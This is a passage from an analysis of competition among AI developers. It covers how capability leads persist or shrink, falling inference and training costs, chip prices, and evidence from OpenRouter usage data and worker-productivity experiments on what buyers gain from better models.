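γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Suppose a player's chance of winning equals its share of the two players' combined strength. If a human champion has a strength of 1, a program with a strength of 99 beats the champion 99 per cent of the time, and a program with a strength of 999 does so 99.9 per cent of the time. The two programs are practically the same for anyone who only wants to beat humans, but the stronger one would win 91 per cent of its games against the weaker one.

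Studies of games such as Hex and Connect Four have found that playing strength rises as a power of training compute, so compute predicts strength well as long as that pattern holds. In chess, a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a developer behind the leader can already build a program good enough to do that. The leader would still have an advantage against other chess programs, but even that may not last, because players close to perfection could end up drawing nearly every game.

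### Dangerous skills and controls on chips

Some dangerous skills resemble playing against a human champion, in that most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include automating a phishing campaign and helping a user reproduce a known software vulnerability. If only the leading developers' models can do these things today, cheaper models will probably be able to later, and further improvement by the leaders won't prevent it.

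Other dangers are more like a match between two programs. An attacker may want to break into as many systems as possible, or to do so faster than defenders can react, so the best model is still worth having after everybody has a good one. Fogelson and colleagues add that attack and defence may depend on different skills, so we can't tell which side will benefit just from knowing that a skill will spread.

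This distinction changes what a government can expect from restricting a rival's chips. Suppose the follower in the table is a country that can't increase its spending on compute because of export controls. A dangerous job of 100 steps has an 88 per cent chance of success with the leader's model in year 5 and a 71 per cent chance with the rival's. By year 20 both are above 98 per cent, so the controls only delay the rival. Measured by job length, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of seven in year 10 to about 50 in year 20, so the controls are a lasting barrier.

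Even lasting controls may give the leader only a small advantage. If they left the rival with a tenth of the leader's effective compute but let that compute grow just as fast, the jobs the rival could complete would always be about 30 per cent shorter than the leader's, and it would reach each new level only ten and a half months later. A large and growing advantage requires controls that keep slowing the rival's growth.

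Export controls may also slow the rival's algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues model a developer whose algorithmic progress depends on the compute it has for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of its compute halves the growth rate of its AI's time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They projected that a one-month time horizon would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that the same horizon at 80 per cent reliability would arrive seven years late. A country under export controls could face similar delays, but shorter ones if it can adopt algorithms that others have published. The model also rules out the possibility that AI research accelerates itself without more chips.

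### How long the long run takes

The theorems give no date by which a meek gap must close. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the timing with a follower whose training budget has stayed at GPT-4's level since March 2023, using METR's older seven-month doubling time. With the constants in their published code, the leader's advantage on four-minute tasks peaks at about 10 percentage points in early 2025. It reaches 34 points on one-hour tasks in autumn 2026 and 47 points on four-hour tasks around the start of 2028. They describe these as stylised estimates, not forecasts.

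In this calculation, the leader's advantage on four-hour tasks shrinks to about 0.2 points by 2040. By then the follower's time horizon is nearly three working years and the leader's is thousands of years. The value of that gap depends on whether anyone has a job that would take one person thousands of years and can't be divided into shorter jobs with a check after each.

Test scores can also stop rising while the skill being tested is still improving. METR revised its task suite in January 2026 but acknowledged that the suite still contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do (METR, 2026). When a leader and a follower both score near the top of such a test, they may be equally good, or the test may be too easy to separate them.

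### Which measure tracks value

The framework can predict how a gap will behave only after someone has chosen the measure. It also leaves out purely positional rewards, such as a contract that goes to whichever model ranks first. The leader can win these rewards every time, even if its advantage is shrinking towards zero.

For investors, whether a lead is worth paying for depends on the choice of measure. If what customers pay for has a ceiling, outspending everyone else gives a company a temporary advantage; otherwise, the advantage lasts as long as the spending does. Fogelson and colleagues call revenue a singularly important measure for this reason. If revenue from larger models stopped growing, the leader could no longer afford to increase its compute exponentially, and the compute gap might shrink.

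The economist Tom Cunningham, who also worked on METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining loss, conjectures that whether the gains have a ceiling depends on the dimensionality of the world, roughly the number of separate factors that affect an outcome. In a high-dimensional world, he would expect returns to larger models to keep rising steadily, leading to a concentrated market with high markups (prices well above costs). In a low-dimensional world, he would expect returns to flatten and many competing developers to sell at low markups.

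In a crude picture, a model has to learn one answer for every combination of factors. With two factors that each take ten values, there are 100 combinations, and a small model can learn them all. With ten such factors there are ten billion, and a larger model can always learn some that a smaller one has missed. Reading handwritten digits could be close to the first case, and running a company perhaps close to the second.

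Cunningham's conjecture bears more on how long the returns last than on how large they are. In the same picture, doubling the number of values a model can distinguish for each factor takes four times as many answers with two factors and 1,024 times as many with ten. A leader in a field with many factors would always have something left to improve, but each improvement would be expensive, and its customers would have to value fine distinctions enough to pay for them.

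## How fast costs are falling, and for whom

The price of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen quickly, and so has the compute a developer needs to train a model to that level. The price of using the best model available, however, has risen. A hospital that is happy with last year's performance therefore pays less each year, and a start-up can match an old model with a smaller training run, but a bank that always wants the best model pays more.

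### The price of a given level of performance

Developers usually charge by the token, but tokens are a poor unit for comparing prices. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so they can use many times more tokens than other models on the same question. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore measured the cost of completing a whole benchmark. They took token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, then multiplied each model's lowest price by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's tests.

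The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software problems). For each one, the researchers fitted the equation

log(price) = β0 + β1 · logit(score) + β2 · t

The logit of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), accounts for each extra percentage point being harder to gain near the top of the scale. With time t in years, β2 gives the yearly change in price among models with the same score. For example, a β2 of −1.67 multiplies the price by e^(−1.67), or 0.19, each year, a 5.3-fold fall. The main results leave out any model that was both more expensive and worse than an earlier one.

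| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models | 90 per cent confidence interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold | 3.3-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in costs at 5- to 10-fold a year. The software result is weak because its confidence interval is consistent with no fall.

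The open-weight columns help separate the effect of better technology on prices from the effect of competition. Rival hosts can undercut an expensive provider of an open-weight model, so the model's price should stay close to the cost of running it. Cheaper hardware accounts for a fall of about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms in a broad sense, including distillation, account for the remaining threefold fall. On AIME, prices for all models fell 2.5 times as fast as prices for open-weight models alone, which suggests that the developers of closed models were also accepting lower profit margins.

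Price cuts that come out of margins can't go on forever and may reverse. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that the list prices of flagship models fell and then rose again, as did the prices of budget models.

High performance has become cheaper much faster than basic performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores, against 1.7-fold in the lowest. New and expensive capabilities therefore tend to become affordable soon, while customers who need only simple answers save much less each year.

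### Why other estimates range from 2 to 900

In 2025, Epoch AI published much higher figures, with prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored higher on GPQA Diamond and cost $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4 on that test fell 40-fold a year.

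Those figures measure the price per token, not per task. If a new reasoning model costs a tenth as much per token but uses eight times as many tokens, the customer's bill falls by only 20 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues give two further reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's data began earlier, when the technology was new and prices may have been falling unusually fast, and its trend lines were based on just over a tenth as many models per benchmark.

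Epoch AI has since moved towards the lower range. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a fall of "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year and acknowledges in a footnote that the older analysis isn't ideal evidence. That analysis ignored reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests or to test questions leaking into training data.

The same article gives an example in which the price per token misleads in the opposite direction. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost around three times as much, but the total bill fell roughly threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

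*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices within the economy and mid-tier categories fell less than twofold a year, taking 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These rates are lower because the models within each tier keep improving. An economy model in 2026 is far more capable than its predecessor as well as somewhat cheaper.

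More recent data suggest that prices are falling faster at high levels of performance. Village, a software company that runs its own index of model prices, reports that GPT-5 did a certain task for 79 cents at release and that a more recent model can do it for roughly 2 cents. The comparison appears alongside Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026). The price fell about 40-fold in the 15 months after GPT-5's release in August 2025, or 20-fold a year. That is well above the 5- to 10-fold average in *The Price of Progress*, but below the 31-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the best-performing models.

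### The rising price of the best model

The same research found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on each benchmark rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the record score costs ten times as much as before. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

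Some of the progress at the frontier therefore reflects extra spending. On GPQA Diamond, models that cost the same to run improved only about half as fast as the frontier. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the frontier improved only 12 to 14 per cent faster before adjusting for cost than after, so a customer with a fixed budget missed little of the progress. The frontier results are based on five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so a few more could easily change the exact rates.

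When frontier prices rise and prices for older performance fall, the gap between them soon becomes large. Suppose a task costs $100 with the best model, frontier prices rise fivefold a year, and the price of a given level of performance falls sevenfold. A year later, the task costs $500 with the new best model and about $14 at the old level of performance. The customer pays 35 times as much for one year's improvement.

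Epoch AI argues that high prices at the frontier don't last. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, and the price falls 5- to 10-fold a year, the same job will cost between $500 and $2,000 two years later. The fall could slow, however, because models may need a minimum size to work well as general agents, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

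### Training a model to match an old one

For training, the usual starting point is a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others. They compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction a year, the same rate as in the meek-models calculation, and about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

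Epoch AI, where Ho worked on the study, now treats this number with considerable caution. The study's statistical model assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. If developers with better methods also tend to train larger models, the analysis can attribute the effect of one to the other. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make true progress up to nine times slower than estimated. The study also covered only pretraining, so it missed any gains from reinforcement learning.

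The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a later and far higher estimate. It finds that, among models released between 2023 and 2025, the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell about 60-fold a year. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, it estimates a rate of decline by drawing a line through the models that successively reached that level with less training compute than any before. The 60-fold figure is a weighted average of these rates, and the median is 16-fold.

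The two figures differ so much because one level had a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, based on only a handful of models. A critic attributed the result to two large, inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looked efficient beside them. Removing both models lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold. The critic accepted that they weren't the main cause but noted how much they had moved the average. The median is safer to use, and MIRI's own overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

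Higher running costs for users also offset some of the savings in training. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, which was seven and a half months older, with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model reasons at length, so it used many more tokens. Each token cost about the same, which made the model more expensive to run.

Epoch AI's best guess, in a February 2026 research review, is that training compute efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Direct comparisons of models tend to give lower figures. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

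### Catching up is not the same as moving ahead

MIRI's figure measures how fast followers can reach a level that somebody else has already reached. Followers know the goal is achievable, can often read how others did it, and can train on text written by the leader's model. None of this helps a leader trying to do something new. Its progress depends on how much the best model would improve if it were trained with better methods and the same compute. That is hard to measure, because nobody trains a giant model with old methods just for comparison.

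The rate for followers strongly affects how long they take to catch up. Suppose a small developer has a hundredth of what a leader spent on a particular model, and chips improve 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed to match a model | Yearly fall in cost, including better chips | Time until 1 per cent of the money is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and others) | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years |
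| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 14-fold | 1.7 years |
| 20-fold (MIRI's overall estimate) | 28-fold | 1.4 years |

Tripling or even septupling the rate shortens the wait by only half or slightly more. The calculation also assumes that the small developer can use every improvement as effectively as the leader, which may not be true.

### Improvements that help large developers most

Researchers call an improvement scale-dependent if it multiplies the value of a large training run by more than that of a small one. For example, a newly published training method might double effective compute in a run of 10^20 operations, with the multiplier doubling again for every tenfold increase in the size of the run, to four at 10^21 and eight at 10^22.

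| | Small developer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (operations) | 10^22 | 10^26 |
| Multiplier from the new method | 8 | 128 |
| Effective compute | 8 × 10^22 | 1.28 × 10^28 |

Both developers get the method free and end up with better models, but the leader's effective compute rises from 10,000 times the small developer's to 160,000 times. With the exponent from the meek-models calculation, the leader's reducible loss drops from 24 per cent of the small developer's to 16 per cent.

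The leader keeps gaining long after everyone has adopted the method. Training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which in this example raises the leader's multiplier by 62 per cent a year. A small developer's fixed budget buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, so its multiplier rises by 11 per cent. Someone who compared the leader's models with the old method would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything new.

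Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured progress comes from changes that save more compute at larger scales. They trained small transformers, the design nearly all current language models use, and small LSTMs, an earlier design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Changes made to the transformer since 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, had small effects that hardly varied with scale.

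The other scale-dependent improvement was the move to "Chinchilla" scaling, which trains a model of a given size on more data than before. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that the total gain since 2012 was about 3,360-fold for the large training runs of 2023, and they attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. For runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have contributed in ten years.

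*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, compares a developer whose compute grew with the frontier from 2017 to 2025 with one that stayed at 10^18 operations. The first developer's efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year, and the second's rose 155-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. These totals seem to come from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper. The smaller gain came almost entirely from the switch to transformers, so a small developer that had already switched would have gained much less.

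Epoch AI has reservations about the evidence because it comes from one paper, whose experiments used at most about 10^18 operations. The paper's conclusions about frontier models extend the trend by another five orders of magnitude. Forethought thinks the paper may understate the effect. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, as a fixed twofold gain, but other researchers have estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold that keep growing with scale. Forethought also suspects, without conclusive evidence, that reinforcement learning works better in large models, because a model has to succeed at a task sometimes before training can reinforce its successes.

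By contrast, at least one technique helps less as compute grows. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but one of the papers that Forethought discusses found that with enough compute it's best not to filter at all.

Better data seem to have been particularly useful to small developers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) discusses nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The article, whose author disclaims any expertise in training language models, suggests a rough breakdown of this 600-fold saving:

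- 6-fold from cheaper hardware
- 5-fold from better learning algorithms
- 2.5-fold from making fuller use of the chips
- 8-fold from better data

Leaving out hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year, much slower than MIRI's 16-fold. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of model, but the difference also fits the idea that recent followers have relied heavily on the leaders, whose models can write training data for them. If leaders stopped publishing their methods and blocked others from training on their outputs, small developers' costs might fall at closer to the slower rate.

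Developers without much compute would also find it harder to discover new methods themselves, because a scale-dependent improvement may look modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment. They could test a method as important as the transformer and discard it.

### What a $5.6 million training run leaves out

In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which DeepSeek priced at a rental rate of $2 an hour. Many people took the $5.6 million figure as proof that almost anyone could now build a frontier model.

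According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), DeepSeek's V3 was the best openly available pretrained model of its time and used about a tenth of the compute of the next best, Llama 3. But the $5.6 million cost covers only the final training run, and DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and experiments.

The experiments that precede a final training run can cost far more than the run itself. Epoch AI concludes from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments, not on final training runs or serving customers. Developers also have to pay for runs that fail. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version during V3's training, but a less experienced team can't count on that.

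Pricing the run at a rental rate also leaves out the upfront cost of acquiring the chips. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 for just under two months. Buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost $61 million, eleven times the price of the run, although the owner could reuse them for later models. A team of 150 people costing $200,000 each would add $30 million a year.

Because DeepSeek published V3's weights and described its methods in detail, another developer could avoid part of this cost by skipping many of the experiments that led to those methods. The cost of the final training run is therefore a better guide to the cost of copying V3 than to what DeepSeek spent creating it, though a copier would still need chips and skilled staff.

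### Chip prices in 2026

Chips keep becoming better value over the long run. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown 49 per cent a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. It changed little until mid-2024, then doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

But small developers often rent their chips, and rental prices rose. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps AI developers find chips to rent, said on-demand capacity was sold out. Half the providers it asked couldn't supply even 64 H100s or the similar H200s, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

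A developer that renewed its contract at the new price got 28 per cent less computing for the same money. If algorithms improved 2.8-fold over the year, its effective compute doubled, whereas under the meek-models calculation it would have almost quadrupled. The largest developers were better protected from the price rise because they sign four- or five-year contracts for huge clusters. They also renewed their contracts for older chips, which kept those chips from smaller customers.

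H100 rental prices were still high in the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that price for actual deals in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, DeepSeek's final training run would cost about $7.6 million on H100s, over a third more than the company reported in 2024.

Reports differ on whether rents are rising or falling. According to the Chinese outlet TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, Silicon Data found that short-term rents for the newer B200 chip were 28 per cent higher in November 2026 than in May, and rents on two-year contracts were 14 per cent higher. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply and falling rents. Both could be right if rents peaked after May and have since fallen, but remain well above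 their May level. If the oversupply lasts, it should help small developers most, because they depend more on short contracts.

### Who sells the cheapest capability

Falling prices would support independence most if they came from many developers, as they seemed to in November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and mid-range prices, while closed models had the highest scores.

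Less than a year later, Village found that closed models were the best buy at almost every price. Its index estimates each model's capability and cost per task, then identifies the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, from 1 per cent to 300 per cent of GPT-5's cost. An open-weight model was the most capable at 41 per cent of these budgets in June 2026 and at 3 per cent by the end of October. Two cheap OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, replaced open models at most of the budgets where open models had led.

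Village built the index itself and uses the results to promote its product, so the exact percentages call for some caution. They also depend on the range of budgets. Widening the range to run from 0.3 per cent of GPT-5's cost to ten times its cost raises the open models' share from 3 to 16 per cent, because very small open models still lead at the lowest budgets.

The open share has fallen sharply before, from 52 per cent at the end of September 2025 to 30 per cent by December. It had risen from 7 per cent early that year, largely because of a single DeepSeek release. Open models seem to gain share suddenly and lose it when closed developers release cheaper versions. October's figure is the lowest in the index's record, which begins in 2024, but one strong open release could reverse much of the fall.

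Village suggests that closed developers can distil their own best models into cheap ones within weeks, and that their huge traffic may make each task cheaper to serve. If so, a small developer can't rely on selling cheap models to avoid competing with the leaders. A company already paying for frontier training can sell small models at little extra cost, and its customers then get low prices without any increase in the number of independent suppliers.

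However, Village's measure counts only the most capable model at each budget. It excludes an open-weight model that is very slightly less capable than a closed one at the same price, even if few customers would notice the difference. It also uses the costs of hosted services, and an organisation with its own hardware may be able to run an open model for less.

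## What buyers pay for and what tasks gain from a better model

In 2025, customers on OpenRouter sent most of their work to closed models, which cost several times as much as open-weight ones. OpenRouter gives software developers access to hundreds of rival models through one account, so they can easily compare prices and switch. If they gained little from a slightly better model, they would buy whichever was cheaper.

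### A large price gap and a small benchmark gap

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) combines benchmark scores with daily prices and token counts collected from OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80 per cent of the tokens and 96 per cent of the revenue. They cost about six times as much as open models on average, yet open models scored about 90 per cent as high on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

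The difference can still be noticeable when an open model scores 90 per cent as high as a closed one. If the closed model gets 80 per cent of questions right and the open one gets 72 per cent, the open model makes 40 per cent more mistakes. But scores don't explain every purchase. Alibaba's open model Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75 per cent to 67 per cent on GPQA and by 52 per cent to 46 per cent on a programming test. Qwen cost $0.18 per million tokens and GPT-4.1 cost $2.00, yet customers used GPT-4.1 far more.

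After allowing for price and benchmark scores, Nagle and Yue found that open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than comparable closed ones, in samples of 82 to 264 models. They estimated that moving customers from each closed model to a cheaper and better open one would have cut average prices by about 71 per cent and raised scores by 14 per cent. They put the possible saving across the whole market at $24.8 billion a year, but this extrapolates from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1 per cent of that market and whose customers may not be typical.

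They also point out that customers could have made some of these savings by switching to a newer closed model, so part of the puzzle is why people keep using old models, whoever makes them.

### Separating capability from habit and trust

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons for paying more. Benchmarks may not measure qualities that matter at work, such as a model's tendency to invent facts. A company may have spent months adapting its instructions to one model. It may also want a supplier it can hold legally responsible, or worry about sending data to an unfamiliar host. Some customers may not know that a better model exists, or may wrongly believe that using an open model makes their data public. Nagle and Yue can't determine how much each reason contributes, but other comparisons hold some of them constant.

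Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked daily use on OpenRouter around several model launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its predecessor lost almost as much use as the new model gained. Both models came from the same company, with about the same price and contract terms, so better capability is most likely why users switched. Use of Google's and OpenAI's leading models hardly changed.

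The pattern seems general. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a summary of a workshop for economists, reports that demand for a new model rarely comes from another developer's customers. Customers respond quickly when a supplier they already use offers a more capable model, and much less when another supplier does.

Buyers are less loyal over longer periods. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 per cent of use, and none of them had existed in February.

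A second comparison holds capability constant by looking at companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host charging 10 per cent more than its rivals processes about 11 per cent fewer tokens. Some of that difference arises because OpenRouter's software sends requests to cheaper hosts unless the customer chooses a specific host. Prices for the same model still vary widely between hosts, and faster hosts tend to charge more, so some customers evidently pay for service as well as for the model.

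Across different models, price seems to matter much less. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) studied 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and found that a 10 per cent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. They conclude that closed developers can charge high prices for important work. But better models cost more and attract more customers, so a simple comparison hides the effect of price. The authors work for OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors.

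How long customers stay with a model is one sign of habit. About 40 per cent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who joined later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these early users had a problem no previous model could solve, and built their systems around the first one that did. If so, a brief lead in capability can win customers who stay after rivals have caught up. But early users may simply be more committed, which would produce the same pattern without lock-in.

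Data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service support the same conclusion. Over half the firms that used its models in a given month used only one, and most of those that used several sent more than 90 per cent of their requests to a single model.

None of these studies measured what customers would pay for support, legal accountability or security alone. The best available indication is the price gap between open and closed models with the same benchmark score. In a regression covering 152 models on sale in December 2025, open models were 87 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same score on an index of benchmarks. By the same estimate, a closed model as cheap as an open one would score about 38 points lower on the index, where the best model scored just over 70. The price gap reflects everything the index misses, as well as competition between hosts, which holds down the prices of open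 models.

Paying more may also make sense when the user's time costs far more than the model, as it did for the lawyer who checked AI-written drafts. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and uses two million tokens in that time. At the average prices of summer 2025, $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones, the closed model costs $3.26 more an hour and pays for itself if it saves the programmer two minutes an hour. The eightfold price difference matters far more to a company that runs agents without supervision.

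### Work that doesn't need the best model

OpenRouter also sorts a sample of requests by subject, which shows where customers choose stronger models. In November and early December 2025, the average index score of the models people used was 51 for programming and 47 for science, but 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Even the programming average was far below the top score, which was over 70. Across all uses, 90 per cent of tokens went to models scoring about 60 or less.

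But the model quality people settle for keeps rising. The model behind the median token scored 30 in January 2025 and 44 by the end of the year, while the average price per token stayed roughly the same. So customers took much of the benefit of falling prices as better models instead of smaller bills. A developer whose models stayed at January's level would have had to find customers who didn't upgrade.

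Prices don't closely follow the stakes of the task. On average, search engine optimisation, the business of getting websites ranked higher, used models costing $1.40 per million prompt tokens, while translation used models costing $0.17 and legal work $0.16. Yet most people would consider a legal error at least as serious as a badly ranked web page. Law firms may buy their AI directly from developers or inside specialised products, in which case OpenRouter handles mainly the cheap and casual legal requests.

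In translation, flat returns did not by themselves produce a market with many sellers. Translation needs the least capable models of any subject in the data, yet it was the most concentrated subject on OpenRouter. It scored almost 8,000 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the market shares in per cent. A market in which one developer has 89 per cent and another has 11 per cent would score roughly the same. When everyone needs only an adequate model, most customers may choose the same cheap one. Its developer is easier to replace, because several others could do the job.

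Open models have become much more popular since then. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a post on the investor Tunguz's blog, puts their share of OpenRouter's tokens at 69.1 per cent in a snapshot from no later than July 2026. Their share of revenue was probably much smaller, at 26 per cent if they still cost about 16 per cent as much as closed models. Estimates of their earlier share of tokens also differ. Demirer and colleagues put it at 25 per cent in December 2025, while Aubakirova and colleagues put it at about a third in late 2025. The direction of the change is clearer than its size, and the cheap closed models released in autumn 2026 may have reversed some of the rise.

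The newsletter Interconnects predicts that a few frontier developers will form an oligopoly like today's cloud industry, while open models create more value in total but spread the revenue across a wide range of companies. SemiAnalysis, the chip research firm, puts more weight on the frontier. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from sectors where frontier intelligence pays best, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored only 12 per cent on the test they built for those sectors, which shows that there is room to improve but not that customers would pay for each improvement.

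SemiAnalysis accepts that the rest of the economy may look different. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that many tasks already can't justify the price of Claude Fable 5.2, one of the best models available.

### Two models with the same index score

If benchmarks miss something that customers notice, some of the spending on closed models that looks wasteful is worthwhile. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that many of the most impressive advantages of frontier models over open ones seem "totally unmeasured on public benchmarks".

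In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results by the standard they apply to people. The models had to find relevant context and use tools, which most benchmarks don't require. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 per cent.

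*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that, in the next generation of models, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. A customer comparing only their index scores would have seen no reason to prefer either.

One reason is that a single index averages different skills. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Research and writing may depend on other abilities that the index barely covers. Hong found that models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

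The size of the gap is uncertain because, with only a dozen or so tasks, one or two unusual results could move the average by several points. It's also hard to say what 17 points are worth. If an employee only has to finish what the model left undone, Fable 5.2 leaves 18 per cent of the work and GPT-6.2 Astra 35 per cent, so the better model roughly halves the employee's share. But no model met Epoch AI's standard on any task, and if an employee has to check and rework everything, the saving is much smaller. The largest gain would come from a model whose work didn't need checking, and neither of these models reached that level.

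### Experiments with professional workers

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) measures more directly what workers gain from a better model. The first of its two experiments randomly assigned 300 professional translators to use one of 13 models or no AI. Experienced translators graded their work, and good grades earned a bonus.

Ten times as much training compute reduced the time per task by 12.3 per cent and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations. Time per task fell by 21.1 per cent for slower translators and by 4.9 per cent for faster ones.

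Smaller models also provided much of the benefit. Merali estimates that a model trained with about 10^23 operations gave 55 per cent of the gain from the largest model in the study, which used around 100 times as much compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations gave 73 per cent.

These results are consistent with the OpenRouter data if better models add little to translation above a certain level of capability, and cheap models have passed that level since the experiment. The models people used for translation in late 2025 scored 32 on average, already above the original GPT-4's 24. Better models still made a difference to translators at the time of the experiment. The market data come from a year later, when most customers seem to have stopped paying for better models.

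The second experiment, in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more varied work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers were assigned to work with one of 13 models or without one. Their tasks took 26 minutes on average and included revising a financial report, analysing a test of two web designs and making presentation slides. Workers earned $15 for an acceptable result and $30 for a good one.

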